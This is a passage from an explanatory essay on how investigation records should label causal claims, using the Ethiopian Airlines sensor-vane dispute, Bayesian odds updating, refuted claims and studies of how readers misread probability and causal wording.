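| Author | EAIB | NTSB and BEA, from Collins's analysis |
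| Date | 23 December 2022 | NTSB comments released 27 December 2022; BEA statement 3 January 2023 |
| Earlier versions | April 2019: authorities deny damage by a foreign object. 2022: a bird strike "may be" a cause | September 2019: investigators receive the test results |

The entry for April 2019 comes from Bekele (2019), who reported the denial when Ethiopia announced its preliminary findings. The later concession that a bird strike "may be" a cause is a change of position, and a record that kept only the latest version would hide it. A report can also link to the wrong version of a document. The BEA says the final Ethiopian report links to a BEA document other than the comments the BEA had asked to have attached.

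The impact record deliberately omits the claim that the object was a bird. That separate claim should be labelled only "hypothesised", because it rests on which birds live near the airport and what usually hits aircraft. A working record should also name whoever chose the label if they did not make the claim themselves. The EAIB, for example, rates its own explanation "most likely" and would presumably object to "hypothesised".

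The crew's actions need separate records because each of the BEA's proposed factors would need a different test. With a single entry that reads "crew error: contributing factor", an analyst could not state what would change the label.

### Updating when new evidence arrives

An investigator who wants a number as well as a label can calculate how far each piece of evidence should shift the odds. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

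new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the first explanation is true, divided by how probable it is if the second is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with even odds, 1 to 1, between an electrical fault and an impact. She then learns that the aircraft had a history of electrical problems, and judges this evidence four times as likely if the cause was an electrical fault than if it was an impact. The odds become 4 to 1, so the probability of an electrical fault is 4/5, or 80 per cent.

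She then receives the test results and judges the shape of the recorded signal to be eight times as likely if an object struck the vane as if there was an electrical fault. The odds of an electrical fault become 4 to 8, or 1 to 2, and its probability falls to 33 per cent. If she had received the evidence in the opposite order, the probability would have fallen from 50 to 11 per cent and then risen to the same 33 per cent.

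*MetaRCA* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in software that traces failures in cloud systems. A language model proposes causal links between types of component, such as slow databases delaying the services that call them. Each link starts with a belief score of 0.5, which the software adjusts as evidence arrives from past incident reports and monitoring data. The software uses the logarithm of the odds so that it can add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. In the example, the two steps are +1.39 and −2.08, which add up to −0.69, or a probability of 33 per cent.

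The software found root causes more accurately than five rival methods on 252 public failures and 59 from a Chinese telecoms company. This shows that the scores help to rank possible causes, but not that links scored 0.8 are real 80 per cent of the time. The scores also describe general tendencies, so the software must combine them with live data to diagnose a particular failure.

The arithmetic depends on two assumptions that investigators often break. One is that each piece of evidence is new. If our investigator counted the Collins results once when the NTSB cited them and again when the BEA did, the odds would become 4 to 64 and the probability of the electrical explanation would drop to 6 per cent, although she had learned nothing from the second citation.

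The other assumption is that one of the two explanations must be true. Suppose she had also considered a flaw in the vane's hub, and had started with 45 per cent for each of the main explanations and 10 per cent for the flaw. Suppose too that she judged a badly built aircraft with a history of faults to be as likely under a flawed hub as under an electrical fault, and the recorded signal to be as likely under a flawed hub as under an impact. The relative weights are then

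- electrical fault: 45 × 4 × 1 = 180
- impact: 45 × 1 × 8 = 360
- flawed hub: 10 × 4 × 8 = 320

Dividing by the total gives 21, 42 and 37 per cent. The neglected explanation, at 37 per cent, is now almost as probable as the leading one, at 42. Collins did consider manufacturing defects and structural failures, and the BEA's "only possible scenario" implies that the analysis ruled them out. These figures only illustrate the risk of leaving such an explanation off the list.

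### Why refuted claims stay on the record

Deleting a refuted claim would make a record shorter but less useful. People who met the claim elsewhere need to be able to learn that it was refuted, and other investigators need to know which tests they can skip. The refutation may also be wrong. If someone later found that a test had used the wrong version of a sensor or model, investigators could not restore the claim from the record. Duggal and colleagues keep invalidated relationships in their graph, with dates and sources, partly so that users can look up what people believed at an earlier time.

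Keeping the claim can mislead readers, because people go on using information after they learn that it is false. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet, then later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. Participants did so less often when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

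A refuted entry should put the word "refuted" before the claim and link to the explanation that replaced it. If there is no replacement, the record should state that the cause is unknown, because readers may otherwise fall back on the old claim.

### Objections to labels

The strongest argument against numerical thresholds is that they give false precision. In the first version of the worked example, an impact has a probability of 67 per cent, just above the Australian threshold of 66. If the investigator had judged the signal seven times as likely under an impact instead of eight, the probability would have been 64 per cent, below the threshold. Nobody can judge such ratios that finely. The Uppsala centre warns that its categories cannot accurately measure how likely a link is, or turn uncertainty into certainty.

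Dropping the numbers does not solve this, because vague words lose information too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts of political events to a few broad categories like those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. But forecasters get regular feedback on their guesses and accident investigators almost never do, so investigators' numbers probably deserve less trust. A range would reflect that uncertainty better than a single figure. The four labels avoid the problem by not grading strength, but then a rough simulation and an excellent one both count as "modelled", and readers have to check the evidence fields to tell them apart.

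Assessors also apply grades inconsistently. *Agreement of Expert Judgment in Causality Assessment of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Arimone et al., 2005) found poor agreement, after allowing for chance, among five senior experts judging suspected drug reactions. Agreement was similarly poor among the air traffic analysts who coded incident reports. Labels based on what somebody did should be easier to apply than labels based on how sure somebody feels, though some cases will still be judgment calls. For instance, a wind-tunnel test is a real experiment, but one editor might label its result observed and another might label it modelled. Nobody appears to have measured agreement on these four labels across real incidents.

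Some evidence suggests that stating a label helps more than stating the rule behind it. Duggal and colleagues gave large language models a synthetic set of claims and told them what counted as confirmation. When the models had to apply the rule themselves, they made unsupported assertions in 19 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the status was already marked, the rate was 0 to 5 per cent. However, this was a company's test of its own idea. Its designers also knew which sources were independent because they had invented them, whereas working that out is much of the labour in a real investigation.

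Human readers often understand graded terms differently from the people who chose them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's national estimates office, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his board had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the IPCC's scale, from which the Australian threshold comes. Readers tended to take "very likely", which officially means more than 90 per cent, as much less than that, even when they had the definitions to hand. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped.

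Causal words create a similar problem. *How Readers Understand Causal and Correlational Expressions Used in News Headlines* (Adams et al., 2017) found that people took "makes" and "increases" as the strongest causal claims and "can cause" as weaker, but did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "is associated with". A reader may therefore see little difference between a hypothesised cause and two events that merely occurred together. A record should explain the link in a full sentence.

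The labels may also disappear when somebody quotes a finding. The NTSB found that an impact had caused the vane to separate and that the object was most likely a bird. A news report said the NTSB had found that the sensor "may have been damaged by a bird strike", which extended the doubt about the bird to the damage itself. News coverage can also drop qualifiers and overstate a causal claim. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared health research with its press releases and news coverage in *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. The study could not show that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that journalists often keep the wording they receive.

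That is a reason to put the qualifier in the claim itself as well as in the next column. "Tests by the sensor's manufacturer indicate that an object broke the vane" is harder to misquote than "An object broke the vane" with "modelled" in the next column.
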